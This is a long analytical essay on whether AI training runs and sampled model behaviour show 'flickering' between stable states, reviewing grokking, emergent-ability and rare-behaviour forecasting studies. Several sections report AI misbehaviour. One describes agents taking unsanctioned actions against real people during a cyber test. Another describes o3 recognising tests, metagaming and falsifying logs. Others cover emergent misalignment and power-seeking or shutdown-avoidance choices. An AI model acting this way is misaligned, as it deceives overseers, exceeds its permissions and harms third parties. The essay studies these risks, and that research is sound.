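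Zhao and colleagues trained models on a counting task, with 250 seeds per model size, and found that the share of successful runs can also fall as models grow. When they widened four-layer models, the share dropped and then recovered. Average accuracy dipped with it, even though the successful runs kept getting better.

Averages can be misleading when scores form two groups. Suppose a team trains a small model with 20 seeds, and 4 runs score 90% while 16 score 5%. The mean is

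(4 × 90 + 16 × 5) / 20 = 22%

which is a score that no run has. If 12 of 20 runs succeed with a larger model, the mean rises to 56% and the most common score jumps from 5% to 90%. A team that trained only one model of each size would have a 48% chance (0.8 × 0.6) of seeing the small one fail and the large one succeed. It might conclude that the ability emerges suddenly at the larger size, although only the probability of success has changed, from 20% to 60%. Even 20 seeds measure this probability poorly, since 4 successes out of 20 are compatible with anything from about 6% to 44%.

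Training large models hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues restarted parts of existing ones. In Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, they reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random weights, then continued training on mixtures of news text and multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. They report 80 restarts for each mixture, although an appendix gives 20 for the larger model.

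When MMLU questions made up 5% of the data, most of the smaller models scored near zero because they did not answer in the required format. With 10% MMLU data, one group still scored near zero while another scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options. With more than 20%, all the models scored about 25% or higher. The larger model did so consistently with 10% MMLU data. Much of the gap between the two groups therefore reflects whether a model had relearned the answer format, rather than how much it knew.

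The groups also appeared in the loss, which can take any value, so they are not just a product of scoring answers as right or wrong. A dip test on the smaller model's losses rejected a single peak (p < 0.001). This p-value is easier to trust than one for satellite pixels because the restarts are independent of each other.

### Runs that may only be late

All 200 runs of a given model used the same data and settings and differed only in random seed. Hidden differences in the environment, one of the main problems with surveys of lakes or forests, therefore can't explain the two groups.

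Training runs might still split into two groups only because some learn later than others. Some networks memorise their training examples and only much later, often abruptly, become accurate on new ones, a pattern called grokking. Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, trained small networks to translate commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. At one learning rate (the size of the weight adjustments), three runs with different random seeds reached 98% accuracy at steps 1,800, 4,000 and 16,000. If all three had been stopped at step 10,000, they would have been counted as two successes and one failure, although the third run only needed more time. A map of tree cover could show the same temporary split into two groups, known as transient bimodality.

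Zhao and colleagues trained their addition models until performance on the training data had levelled off, but accuracy on longer sums could still have been changing. The learning rate also fell almost to zero by the end of each run, so a model that had not yet learned the general method had little chance of learning it. Some of the failed models may have been in a stable state, while others may have needed more training. Continuing the failed runs at a constant learning rate would help distinguish the two.

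### A run that swings between two grammar rules

The closest match to a flickering lake is in *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024), for which Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis trained small language models to turn statements into questions. The correct rule moves the main clause's auxiliary to the front, so the question for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" starts with "does". A simpler rule moves the first auxiliary, so the question wrongly starts with "doesn't". Both rules fit every question in the training data, but only the correct rule fits the test sentences. Test accuracy is therefore 100% for a model that always follows the correct rule and 0% for one that always follows the simpler rule.

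Qin and colleagues trained models with 50 seeds for 300,000 steps each, saving a checkpoint every 2,000 steps. On sentences like those in the training data, all the runs performed alike and remained accurate. On the test sentences, accuracy fell to 0% in every run trained on the original data once its training loss had levelled off. Accuracy then began to rise, but in many runs it swung widely, and in some it was still swinging at the end of training.

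There is good evidence for two stable states here. With the same mixture of training sentences, some seeds settled at 0% and others at 100%, and all the stable runs ended at one of these scores. When Zhao and colleagues trained similar six-layer models for twice as long, they also found groups near both scores. Their three-layer models scored around 70%, which suggests these models had learned neither rule consistently.

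It is less clear whether the unstable runs switched between these two states. Qin and colleagues found that the least stable runs tended to end with intermediate scores, and that the two peaks were clear only after they excluded such runs. A model that scores 50% may follow one rule for some kinds of sentence and the other for the rest. A swing from 30% to 60% could then mean that the model switched rules for a few kinds of sentence, without moving entirely from one state to the other.

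Their measure of instability can't settle this. It is called total variation, and it is the average change in accuracy from one checkpoint to the next:

TV = (1/n) Σ |Aₜ − Aₜ₋₁|

Here Aₜ is the accuracy at checkpoint t and n is the number of changes. A run that jumps ten times between 0% and 100% over 150 intervals has a TV of 10/150, or about 0.067. A run that stays near 50% and moves up or down by 6.7 points at every checkpoint has the same TV, but only the first run is switching between the two rules. A histogram of each run's scores would distinguish them, and how long each spell near 0% or 100% lasted would show whether the balance between the two rules was shifting.

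Qin and colleagues found that the variety of the training data affected how often runs were unstable. They varied the number of different sentence structures in the part of the data that favours the correct rule. Models memorised the structures when there were fewer than 5 and reliably learned the correct rule when there were at least 50. Accuracy swung most when there were 5 to 20. Because the number of structures stayed the same throughout each run, the experiment doesn't show what happens as a single run approaches a tipping point.

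### When the noise fades

A lake that flickers before it collapses stops switching because one state takes over, but a training run can stop switching because its learning rate has been lowered. The batches differ at random, so each weight update is partly noise, and a lower learning rate weakens that noise.

Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much this matters in a very small network with 170 parameters and two patterns to learn. When they started it from random weights, it learned both patterns in about 10 epochs (passes through the data). When they started it in a state where it had learned only one, it stayed there for about 5,500 epochs and then abruptly learned the other. The average wait τ followed

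ln τ = constant + c × B/η

where η is the learning rate, B is the number of examples in a batch and c depends on the height of the barrier. This has the same form as Kramers' formula for residence times, with η/B in place of the noise strength σ². The line fitted the measured waits closely (R² = 0.991).

If larger models behave the same way, halving the learning rate doubles the exponent. An exponent of 4 would become 8, and the average stay would be about 55 times as long. Qin and colleagues lowered the learning rate steadily during each run, so a run could stop switching even if both rules were still equally stable. The rule it ended with might be the one it happened to be using when the noise became too weak to make it switch.

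The small network's outcome depended on where it started, which is good evidence that a second state can exist under the same training conditions. But Ersoy and Wiesner report escapes in only one direction. To look for flickering, they could adjust the penalty on large weights, the driver in their model, until the two states have equal loss. With enough noise, the network might then cross between them in both directions.

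### Eighty crossings of one line

Xu's networks crossed back and forth much more often when they had to work out how deeply nested each bracket was in a string of 24, after training on only 50 strings. At the highest learning rate, test accuracy crossed 98% between 80 and 87 times in each of three runs. One run first passed 98% at step 900 but did not stay above it for three measurements in a row until step 11,900. Xu suggests that with so little data, the network may enter and leave shallow basins, which would make this a kind of flickering.

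The number of crossings doesn't show that the networks ever stayed in a state, though. The reported times suggest one measurement every 100 steps, or about 200 in a run of 20,000 steps. If each measurement independently had a 30% chance of being above the line, we would expect 200 × 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 84 crossings, and the observed counts are close to this. The networks may have switched states between measurements, or their accuracy may have fluctuated around a single level.

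Three good measurements in a row also don't mean that a run has settled. The other two runs reached three in a row at steps 2,900 and 3,700, but most of their crossings came later, since measuring every 100 steps allows at most 37 crossings by step 3,700.

### Answers that come and go

Larger models also gain and lose correct answers during training. In *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) further trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and tested eight checkpoints from each run. Answers to many questions went from wrong to right and back to wrong. Depending on the model and the test, between 6.4% and 56.1% of the questions had a correct answer at some checkpoint but a wrong one at the last. These are percentages of all the questions, according to the paper's definition, although its abstract describes them as percentages of the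 final errors.

The highest figure is no more than guessing would produce. It comes from GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions with four options each, on which the final model scored 25.3%. With random guesses at eight checkpoints, the probability of a wrong last answer and at least one earlier correct one is

0.75 × (1 − 0.75⁷) ≈ 65%

This is more than the 56.1% that Li and colleagues measured. Guessing is a poor explanation for the changes on MATH-500, because models have to work out an answer rather than choose one. But the figures there were lower, between 6.4% and 29.8%.

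Even there, a changed answer doesn't necessarily mean that the model has changed state. Li and colleagues always used the model's most probable next word, which removes the randomness of sampling. But if two words are almost equally probable, a tiny change in the weights can reverse their order and change the rest of the answer. The answer to a borderline question could therefore switch between right and wrong many times while the model's ability stayed almost the same.

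A separate experiment compared 64 answers from the last checkpoint with 64 spread over all eight checkpoints. The spread-out answers solved over 19 percentage points more of the problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. Spreading the answers would not have helped if the chance of solving each problem had been the same at every checkpoint, so the checkpoints probably differed. But there are only 30 problems, and a steady loss of variety in the answers during training could produce the same gain without any switching.

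*Agentic-OPD* (2026) has a much denser record, with 100 checkpoints taken five steps apart in one run. A 3-billion-parameter model learned to answer questions using a search tool. The last checkpoint solved 2,808 tasks, but 4,553 tasks were each solved by at least three checkpoints. Requiring three successes removes tasks that a single checkpoint solved by luck, but a task with a constant 5% chance of success at each checkpoint would still pass about 88% of the time. The order of the successes would be more informative. If the model switches between states that last for many checkpoints, its correct answers to a task should come in long unbroken streaks, while correct answers to borderline tasks should be scattered.

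A model's score can also fall because more of its attempts end early. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) retested a coding model on tasks it had not trained on since before step 350. Between steps 350 and 500, its average reward on one set of these tasks fell from 0.952 to 0.851. The number of attempts that ended early, because the output was badly formatted or cut off, rose from 3 to 28 out of 1,200, and each received a reward of −1. If a solved task earns 1, the 25 extra failures explain at most 0.04 of the 0.10 drop. The rest looks like real forgetting, but two checkpoints are too few to show flickering, because the score would have to fall and then recover.

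### Abilities that disappear for good

Some abilities appear during training and then fade. One is in-context learning, in which a model picks up a new task from examples in its input without any change to its weights. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023) found that this ability could emerge in small models and then disappear with much longer training, even as the training loss kept falling. Earlier work had stopped after 500,000 steps, before the ability peaked, so the ability looked permanent.

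Later studies mostly describe gradual replacement. *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (2024) found that a method that did better on the training data slowly replaced one that did better on unfamiliar data. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025), two strategies coexisted from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences, while the balance shifted from in-context learning towards a strategy that relied partly on knowledge stored in the weights.

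*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) summarises an explanation for why in-context learning can appear and then fade. For rare categories, learning from the input is more accurate at first, but storing the answers in the weights becomes more accurate once the model has seen enough examples. In-context learning would then be a temporary phase rather than a stable state. Either way, a single rise and fall isn't flickering, which requires repeated switching between states.

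### Reversals that follow the training data

Fine-tuning (further training, usually on a narrow task) can also change behaviour well outside that task. For example, models trained to write insecure code sometimes give harmful answers to unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tested eight checkpoints over 40 training steps. On average, models had learned 93% of the coding task before the harmful behaviour appeared. In five of the seven combinations of model and seed that developed it, stopping earlier would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the coding skill.

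The method looks for the last checkpoint before the behaviour first appears, so it treats the change as a single event. If the behaviour had flickered, a checkpoint that seemed safe might have been saved during a brief return to normal. With only eight checkpoints, the timing and length of these returns would be hard to measure.

In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), models became misaligned after training on harmful examples, recovered after training on harmless ones, and could repeat the cycle. These cycles are not flickering, because the models changed when the researchers changed the training data, much as the Chinese monsoon appears to have followed changes in sunlight. At first, a few harmless examples seemed to reverse the misalignment almost at once, but this was largely because the two sets of examples differed in length. The researchers also could not reproduce an internal phase transition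 that others had linked to the start of misalignment.

Ordinary training data could have a similar effect if its composition changes during the run. Chen (2026), in *Conflicting Supervision Moves Commitment, Not Capability*, trained a model on the same problems written in two correct but incompatible conventions. When the two conventions alternated and the learning rate decayed, the final models used one of them for 41–49% of their answers. When all the examples of one convention came first, the figure was 87%. With a constant learning rate, the order mattered even when the conventions alternated.

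The total number of problems the models could solve hardly changed, but a test that accepts only one convention would show a large gain or loss. Chen tested only the final models, not checkpoints from during training. Still, the result suggests that a model trained on alternating blocks of data could seem to flicker when it was only following changes in the data. Researchers could check for this by training several models with different starting weights on the same data in the same order. If the reversals come at the same steps in every run, the data are probably causing them.

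### Early warnings applied to grokking

Some researchers have looked for statistics that change before an abrupt improvement. Xu's measure tests whether the order of two batches matters. Starting from the current weights, it updates the model on batch A and then batch B, goes back, and does the same in the opposite order. The measure, which Xu calls the commutator defect, is

D = |θ_AB − θ_BA| / (|ηg_A| |ηg_B|)

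where θ_AB and θ_BA are the weights after the two sequences, g_A and g_B are the adjustments each batch calls for, and η is the step size used in the test. D is zero if the order makes no difference.

D rose before grokking in 11 of the command-translation runs and at least 14 of the bracket runs. On both tasks, some disturbances that increased D made grokking happen earlier, and suppressing the related part of the weight adjustments delayed or prevented grokking. These effects make a connection between D and grokking more plausible than a correlation alone would.

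It is much less precise as a forecast. At one learning rate in the bracket task, the alarm came at steps 1,000, 9,000 and 13,500 in three runs, which then grokked at steps 44,000, 32,000 and 29,000, so the run with the earliest alarm grokked last. One of the command-translation runs grokked without any alarm. False alarms are also possible. The alarm requires only a tenfold rise, provided that D also passes a fixed minimum, and Xu's earlier work found a 30- to 50-fold rise in similar networks that never grokked.

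D does not measure variance or autocorrelation, and a rise in D doesn't show that the network has visited a second state. *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers* (2026) also examines patterns in the weight adjustments around the time of grokking, rather than repeated changes in behaviour. Ecological ideas have reached this research, since *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) cites the classic paper on early-warning signals for critical transitions.

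### A record that would show flickering

None of these studies directly tests whether a model flickers between two stable states before it settles. Qin and colleagues come closest, because they followed single runs and knew what the two states should look like. They did not report how long the runs stayed near each state, or whether early swings predicted which rule a run would end up with.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that tests of intermediate checkpoints give limited assurance about the final model, because abilities can appear after a little more training. Flickering would make safety tests even less reliable, because a harmful behaviour might already have appeared during training but be absent from the checkpoint that researchers tested.

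A direct test for flickering would need checkpoints much closer together than the shortest time the model stays in either state. Researchers would also have to test each checkpoint several times to separate a change in the model from variation in its answers. For a question that a model gets right 25% of the time, an estimate from 64 answers has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so a 10-point difference between two checkpoints could easily be chance.

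Unlike a lake, a training run can be restarted many times from the same point. Researchers could restart several copies from one checkpoint, each with the remaining data in a different order. *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) found that tiny changes to the weights early in training made otherwise identical runs diverge, but that this sensitivity faded quickly. *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* (2026) restarted language models from several checkpoints after tiny changes. At a sensitive checkpoint, the next weight adjustment differed from the original by almost its full size, compared with no more than 4% at a stable one. These studies mainly compare weights and losses, but the same design would work for behaviour.

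Suppose researchers restart 20 copies from a checkpoint where the model follows the old rule, and 8 of them switch to the new rule within 2,000 steps. If departures happen at a constant rate, the average stay under the old rule is

−2,000 / ln(12/20) ≈ 3,900 steps

If 16 of 20 copies switch when restarted from a later checkpoint, the average stay has dropped to about 1,200 steps. A difference this large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. Restarting copies from checkpoints where the model follows the new rule would show whether returns to the old rule were becoming rarer, as they should if the balance was shifting toward the new rule.

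All the copies would need the same constant learning rate, because a lower rate makes them stay longer in both states. They would also need the optimiser's running record of past adjustments, which many training methods use to calculate the next adjustment. *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* found that small changes to this record could make runs diverge, just as changes to the weights did, so a saved copy of the weights alone is not enough to restart the same run.

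## AI behaviours that appear in only some samples

After training ends, a model's weights stay fixed, but its answers to the same question can still differ. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible token a score, and a program turns the scores into probabilities and draws a token at random. The usual formula is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σ exp(zⱼ/T)

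where zᵢ is the score of token i and T is the temperature, a setting that the developer or user chooses. Suppose a model is about to answer a dubious request and has only two plausible openings, a refusal with a score of 2.2 and an agreement with a score of 0. At T = 1 it agrees about 10% of the time. At T = 0.5 it agrees about 1.2% of the time, and close to T = 0 it practically never does. Later tokens depend on earlier ones, so this single draw can decide the whole answer.

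If every sample starts from the same prompt in a new conversation, nothing carries over from one sample to the next. A behaviour with a 10% rate has a 10% chance of appearing in the next sample, whether it appeared in the last one or has been absent for fifty. In a lake, a turbid summer makes another more likely. Samples from a fixed model have no such link, so their order contains no information and there is no residence time to measure.

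The formula resembles the one that links a potential to how often a system visits each value. But every sample starts from the same place, so the model has no barrier to cross between one answer and another. Hysteresis is also impossible. If a tester strengthens an incentive in the prompt step by step and then weakens it again, with a new conversation each time, the rate of the behaviour at each strength must be the same on the way down as on the way up, apart from chance. This may not hold if a company updates the model between tests or a memory feature carries text from one conversation to the next.

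### What an average can hide

Suppose researchers run 100 prompts 20 times each and see a behaviour in half of all the samples. If every prompt has a 50% rate, the number of appearances per prompt varies around 10 with a variance of 20 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 5. If half of the prompts always produce the behaviour and the other half never do, every count is 0 or 20 and the variance is 100. In general,

variance = n p̄(1 − p̄) + n(n − 1)v

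where n is the number of samples per prompt, p̄ the average rate and v the variance of the rates across prompts. With half of the prompts at 20% and half at 80%, v is 0.09 and the counts have a variance of about 39. With one sample per prompt, the second term disappears and the variance is 0.25 in all three cases. A test that runs each prompt once therefore can't tell them apart.

The two prompts are different conditions, so even a variance of 100 is not evidence of alternative stable states. The two groups are more like forest on wet land and savanna on dry land than like two states under the same rainfall.

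Real prompts differ widely in how often attempts succeed. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) analysed repeated attempts by small models at 128 mathematics problems, and repeated attempts to get leading models to comply with 159 harmful requests. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of k independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance that every attempt fails therefore shrinks exponentially as k grows, and the data for individual prompts matched this.

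The average over prompts approached 100% much more slowly, because a few prompts had extremely low success rates and kept failing. One model, Llama 3 8B, had no such prompts, and its average rose faster. The mix of prompts alone can therefore produce the shape of an average curve, without any change in the model.

### When earlier outputs feed later ones

A long conversation has a history, because each reply becomes part of the input for the next. So does an agent run, in which a model works on a task by taking many actions and reading the results. Suppose an agent shows some behaviour in 10% of its steps. If the steps were independent, the chance of the behaviour would be 10% at each step, regardless of the step before. But if the chance is 80% after a step with the behaviour and 2.2% after a step without it, the overall rate is still about 10%, and the behaviour comes in spells that last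 five steps on average, with gaps averaging about 45 steps. Such spells have a residence time, so flickering is conceivable.

Some real agent runs show this kind of clustering. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered that agents in a cybersecurity test had taken unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the internet. It found 19 such actions in 122 runs of the test, all in the same 10 runs. If the actions had been spread randomly, they would have appeared in about 18 runs. One action may have made the next more likely, or a single plan may have required several. But the test also involved several models, so, as with mixed prompts, the clustering may simply reflect that some were more prone to such actions than others.

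In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) looked for stable states in conversations between models. They had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns and converted each reply into 384 numbers representing its content. When a model debated a copy of itself, the replies started in a region shared by all the models and moved towards an end region typical of that model. This also happened when the copies had neutral roles instead of opposing ones. When they repeated selected debates with three seeds, the debates ended in similar places.

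Their measure of how distinct these regions are is less convincing. It divides the average squared distance between a model's endpoints and those of the nearest other model by the spread of the model's own endpoints. They treat values above 1 as a sign of separation. But the measure equals

1 + (W_B + D²)/W_A

where W_A and W_B are the spreads of the two sets of endpoints and D is the distance between their centres. It can't fall below 1, and two models with identical endpoints would score 2. The repeated debates are better evidence.

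Each model has only one end region, so it cannot flicker between regions. The closest thing to flickering in Ko and Geiping's review is earlier work in which a model repeatedly paraphrased its own text and ended up alternating between two versions. This alternation is a regular cycle, like the one proposed for the plants in Botshol.

*Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (Kaplanski, 2026) comes closer by separating brief changes from lasting ones. Kaplanski fed a small model, GPT-4o mini, its own output for 30 steps and sorted the texts into clusters. Even when he inserted nothing, two runs from the same prompt ended in different clusters about 35% of the time. When he inserted about 40 tokens of text written to fit in, the run ended in a different cluster from its undisturbed counterpart about half the time. Larger insertions raised this to about 67% at most.

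Whether a change lasted depended heavily on how much text the loop kept. When it kept only the latest 12,000 characters, inserting 400 tokens moved about 36% of runs out of their original cluster, and they were still outside it at the end. When it kept the full history, this happened in about 50% of runs with 400 tokens inserted and 75–80% with 1,500. A lasting change may therefore occur because the inserted text is still in the input, rather than because the model has reached a stable state.

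The clusters are also a weak stand-in for basins of attraction. Kaplanski used K-means, which divides data into a chosen number of groups even if no gaps separate them, so a run can change cluster without crossing any barrier. He inserted text only once per run and did not test whether runs switched back and forth between clusters more often, or returned less easily, as outside pressure grew.

### Behaviour too rare to appear in a test

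A behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 samples has a 99% chance of not appearing in a test of 100, but would appear about 100 times in a million uses. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to predict such cases from small tests. For each query, they estimate the probability p that the model's answer shows the behaviour. They convert it to a score,

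ψ = −ln(−ln p)

and fit a straight line between the scores of the ten riskiest queries and the logarithm of how rare queries that risky are. Extending the line gives the risk to expect from the worst query in a much larger set.

For example, suppose the worst query in 100 has a 0.1% chance of producing the behaviour and the worst in 1,000 has a 1% chance. Between the two, −ln p falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If the straight-line trend continues, −ln p loses a further third of its value with each tenfold increase in queries. The forecast is therefore about 4.6% for the worst query in 10,000 and 13% for the worst in 100,000.

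Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some must have been much further off.

They also used multiple-choice questions to test for actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Those forecasts were off by an average of 5 percentage points. The average error was 14 points when no query in the small test had made the model choose the harmful option more than half the time, which is when a forecast is most useful.

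All these forecasts are for one fixed model that receives more queries. The worst query gets worse only because there are more queries, so a rising forecast doesn't mean that the model is becoming less stable or that its successor will show the behaviour more often. The method also assumes that future queries will resemble the ones in the test, which wouldn't hold for an attacker who learns from failed attempts.

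Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, forecast how many problems a model will solve at least once in many attempts. They model the spread of success rates with a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1, and give more of the samples to the hardest problems. The forecast depends heavily on the spread. If every problem has a 1% success rate, the model will solve 63% of them in 100 attempts at each. If the rates average 1% but follow a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 99, it will solve 50%.

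Their forecasts came closer than those of earlier methods to the results of 10,000 real attempts per problem. But they assume that each attempt is independent and has a fixed probability, and they exclude attempts that build on earlier ones, such as a model correcting its code after an error message. The method therefore applies to independent samples, in which flickering can't occur.

### From smaller models to larger ones

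A low rate might still foretell what a later model will do. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, tested this on abilities that seem to appear suddenly as models grow. They suspected that small models already had these abilities at rates too low for ordinary tests to detect. They therefore sampled answers until one or two were correct, up to about 100,000 times, and divided the number of correct answers by the number of attempts. From the usual relationship between model size and loss, they derived

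P = exp(−cN^(−α))

where P is the success rate, N is the number of parameters, and c and α are constants to estimate.

They fitted the curve to models with 0.03 to 1.5 billion parameters and used it to predict the performance of a model with 2.4 billion. For one set of coding problems, they predicted a success rate of 5.987%, and the real figure was 5.990%. Their other three predictions were off by about 2%, 3% and 19%. This is good evidence that very low success rates can help predict a larger model's performance, but the larger model was only 1.6 times the size of the biggest one in the fit.

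The lowest rates are also less certain than they look. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000 and sampling stops at the first success, the estimate averages about 7 in 1,000, because an occasional early success produces a very high estimate.

On five of eight tasks with deliberately unusual patterns, success rose faster than the formula allows. Hu and colleagues could fit a different curve to these results afterwards, but they had not predicted them. On these tasks, a low success rate came before a steep rise but was not enough to predict how steep it would be. On the other three tasks, one or two of the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts, so they had no measurable success rate.

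They suggest that the faster rise happens when a second internal mechanism for the task overtakes the first as models grow. Both mechanisms could exist in the same model at once, and no model would have to switch between them, so this is not necessarily a change of state. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes later work that used simpler related tasks to predict such abilities and found them harder to predict than other abilities, though not entirely unpredictable.

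### A network attack that sometimes succeeds

A 2026 example involves a much more capable model. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports a test on a simulated company network, where a complete attack requires 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint had succeeded in 6 of 10.

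The 95% confidence intervals are about 11–60% for 3 successes in 10 and 31–83% for 6, so they overlap widely. If both checkpoints had the same success rate, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 37% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 30% to 60%, AISI would need about 40 attempts with each checkpoint. The ten attempts do show that the earlier checkpoint could complete the attack under test conditions.

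Other results make a real improvement more likely. In 3 of 10 attempts, the newer checkpoint also completed a second simulated attack that the earlier one had been unable to complete. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* describes the earlier checkpoint as very close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in cyber abilities and the newer one as much better than GPT-5.5 at developing exploits for security flaws. But the second simulated attack does not support treating occasional successes as a warning, because AISI had seen none before the newer checkpoint completed it.

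The completion rate can also double without any second state. Suppose each of the 32 steps has the same independent chance of failing, and a failure ends the attempt. A 30% completion rate then implies a 3.7% chance of failure at each step, and cutting that to 1.6% would raise the completion rate to 60%. Real steps are neither independent nor equally hard, but the example shows how a modest improvement in reliability can look like a large change in behaviour. The rate also depends on the token budget. AISI allowed each attempt up to 100 million tokens and expected a larger budget to improve the results.

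### Reasoning about being tested

The other rising rate comes from a single training run. In OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) examined part of the training of the company's o3 model, before any safety training. They used tests from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, that check whether a model will deceive or break rules. The share of samples in which the model recognised such a test in its written reasoning rose from 2% to 20.6%. On tests of ability, the share stayed at zero throughout.

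The early 2% did come before a much higher rate. But each rate is an average over many separate conversations with one checkpoint, so the rise shows a change in probability, not a model switching between two states. Each rate is also an average over different test scenarios. Reasoning about evaluation became more common during training in a scenario where the researchers told the model that a high score would prevent its release, but not in a version where a low score would.

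The changes after this stage of training are a better test of whether a rate predicts later behaviour. OpenAI also tracked a broader category it calls metagaming, which is reasoning about grading or oversight from outside the scenario. Between the end of this stage and the released model, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of samples in a scenario about falsifying logs. It hardly changed in an impossible coding task (62.1% to 58.3%) and rose from 23.5% to 54.5% in the scenario about scoring too well. A forecast that high rates would stay high and low rates would stay low would have been correct only for the coding task.

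In the log scenario, the rate of misaligned actions also fell, from 95.2% to 0.7%. The behaviour seems to have almost disappeared, but OpenAI does not know whether the model stopped reasoning about oversight or only stopped writing that reasoning down. In a scenario about hiding answers from a safety board, the rate of misaligned actions fluctuated during training but ended close to where it began. Like the swings in grammar accuracy, these fluctuations alone don't show that the model was moving between two states.

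In other models, reasoning about being tested has stayed rare. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) scored 3,000 outputs from each of six openly available models for such reasoning, using prompts from MASK, a test of honesty. At least 93.9% of each model's outputs showed no sign of it, and most of the rest contained only weak or ambiguous signs.

The paper also reports results for one of these models, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, at three stages of training. The share of outputs with any sign of awareness rose from 0.5% before fine-tuning to 3.7% after training on example answers, then fell to 2.5% after training on preferences between answers. Clear signs appeared in about 10, 5 and 7 of the 3,000 outputs at these three stages. These results don't contradict OpenAI's, since the models, prompts and training were different, but they show that a low rate can stay low. Such cases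 may be more common than published examples suggest, because researchers are more likely to write about a behaviour that grew, much as ecologists wrote about lakes that collapsed.

### Whether to call it flickering

Measuring a low rate is useful whether or not the model has two stable states. It shows that the model can produce the behaviour and gives a rough idea of how often users will encounter it. OpenAI confirmed metagaming in about 0.03% of the ChatGPT replies it sampled, which would be 300 in a million. Behaviour at a low rate is already a risk, so developers have reason to take it seriously without proof of a second state. The measured rate also gives them a baseline for comparing later checkpoints, provided they draw enough samples. Detecting a rise from 2% to 4% with 80% reliability takes about 1,100 samples from each checkpoint.

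Calling the low rate flickering makes the stronger claim that the model has two stable states with a barrier between them, that the old state is losing stability, and that a lasting change is becoming more likely. None of the studies of repeated samples has shown this. Someone who accepted the analogy might expect a 10% rate to rise until the behaviour took over, although it could stay at 10% for as long as the model is in use. They might also expect the change to be hard to reverse, but further training moved o3's rates a long way in both directions.

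The term "flickering" could still turn out to fit long agent runs. Researchers could test this by restarting copies of a run, as they could with a training run. They would save the run just after the agent begins the unwanted behaviour, then continue it many times under increasing pressure towards that behaviour, such as a tighter deadline. If fewer continuations returned to normal as the pressure grew, that would be a sign that the term fits. Researchers would also need to limit how much old text stays in the input, so that only the pressure changes.
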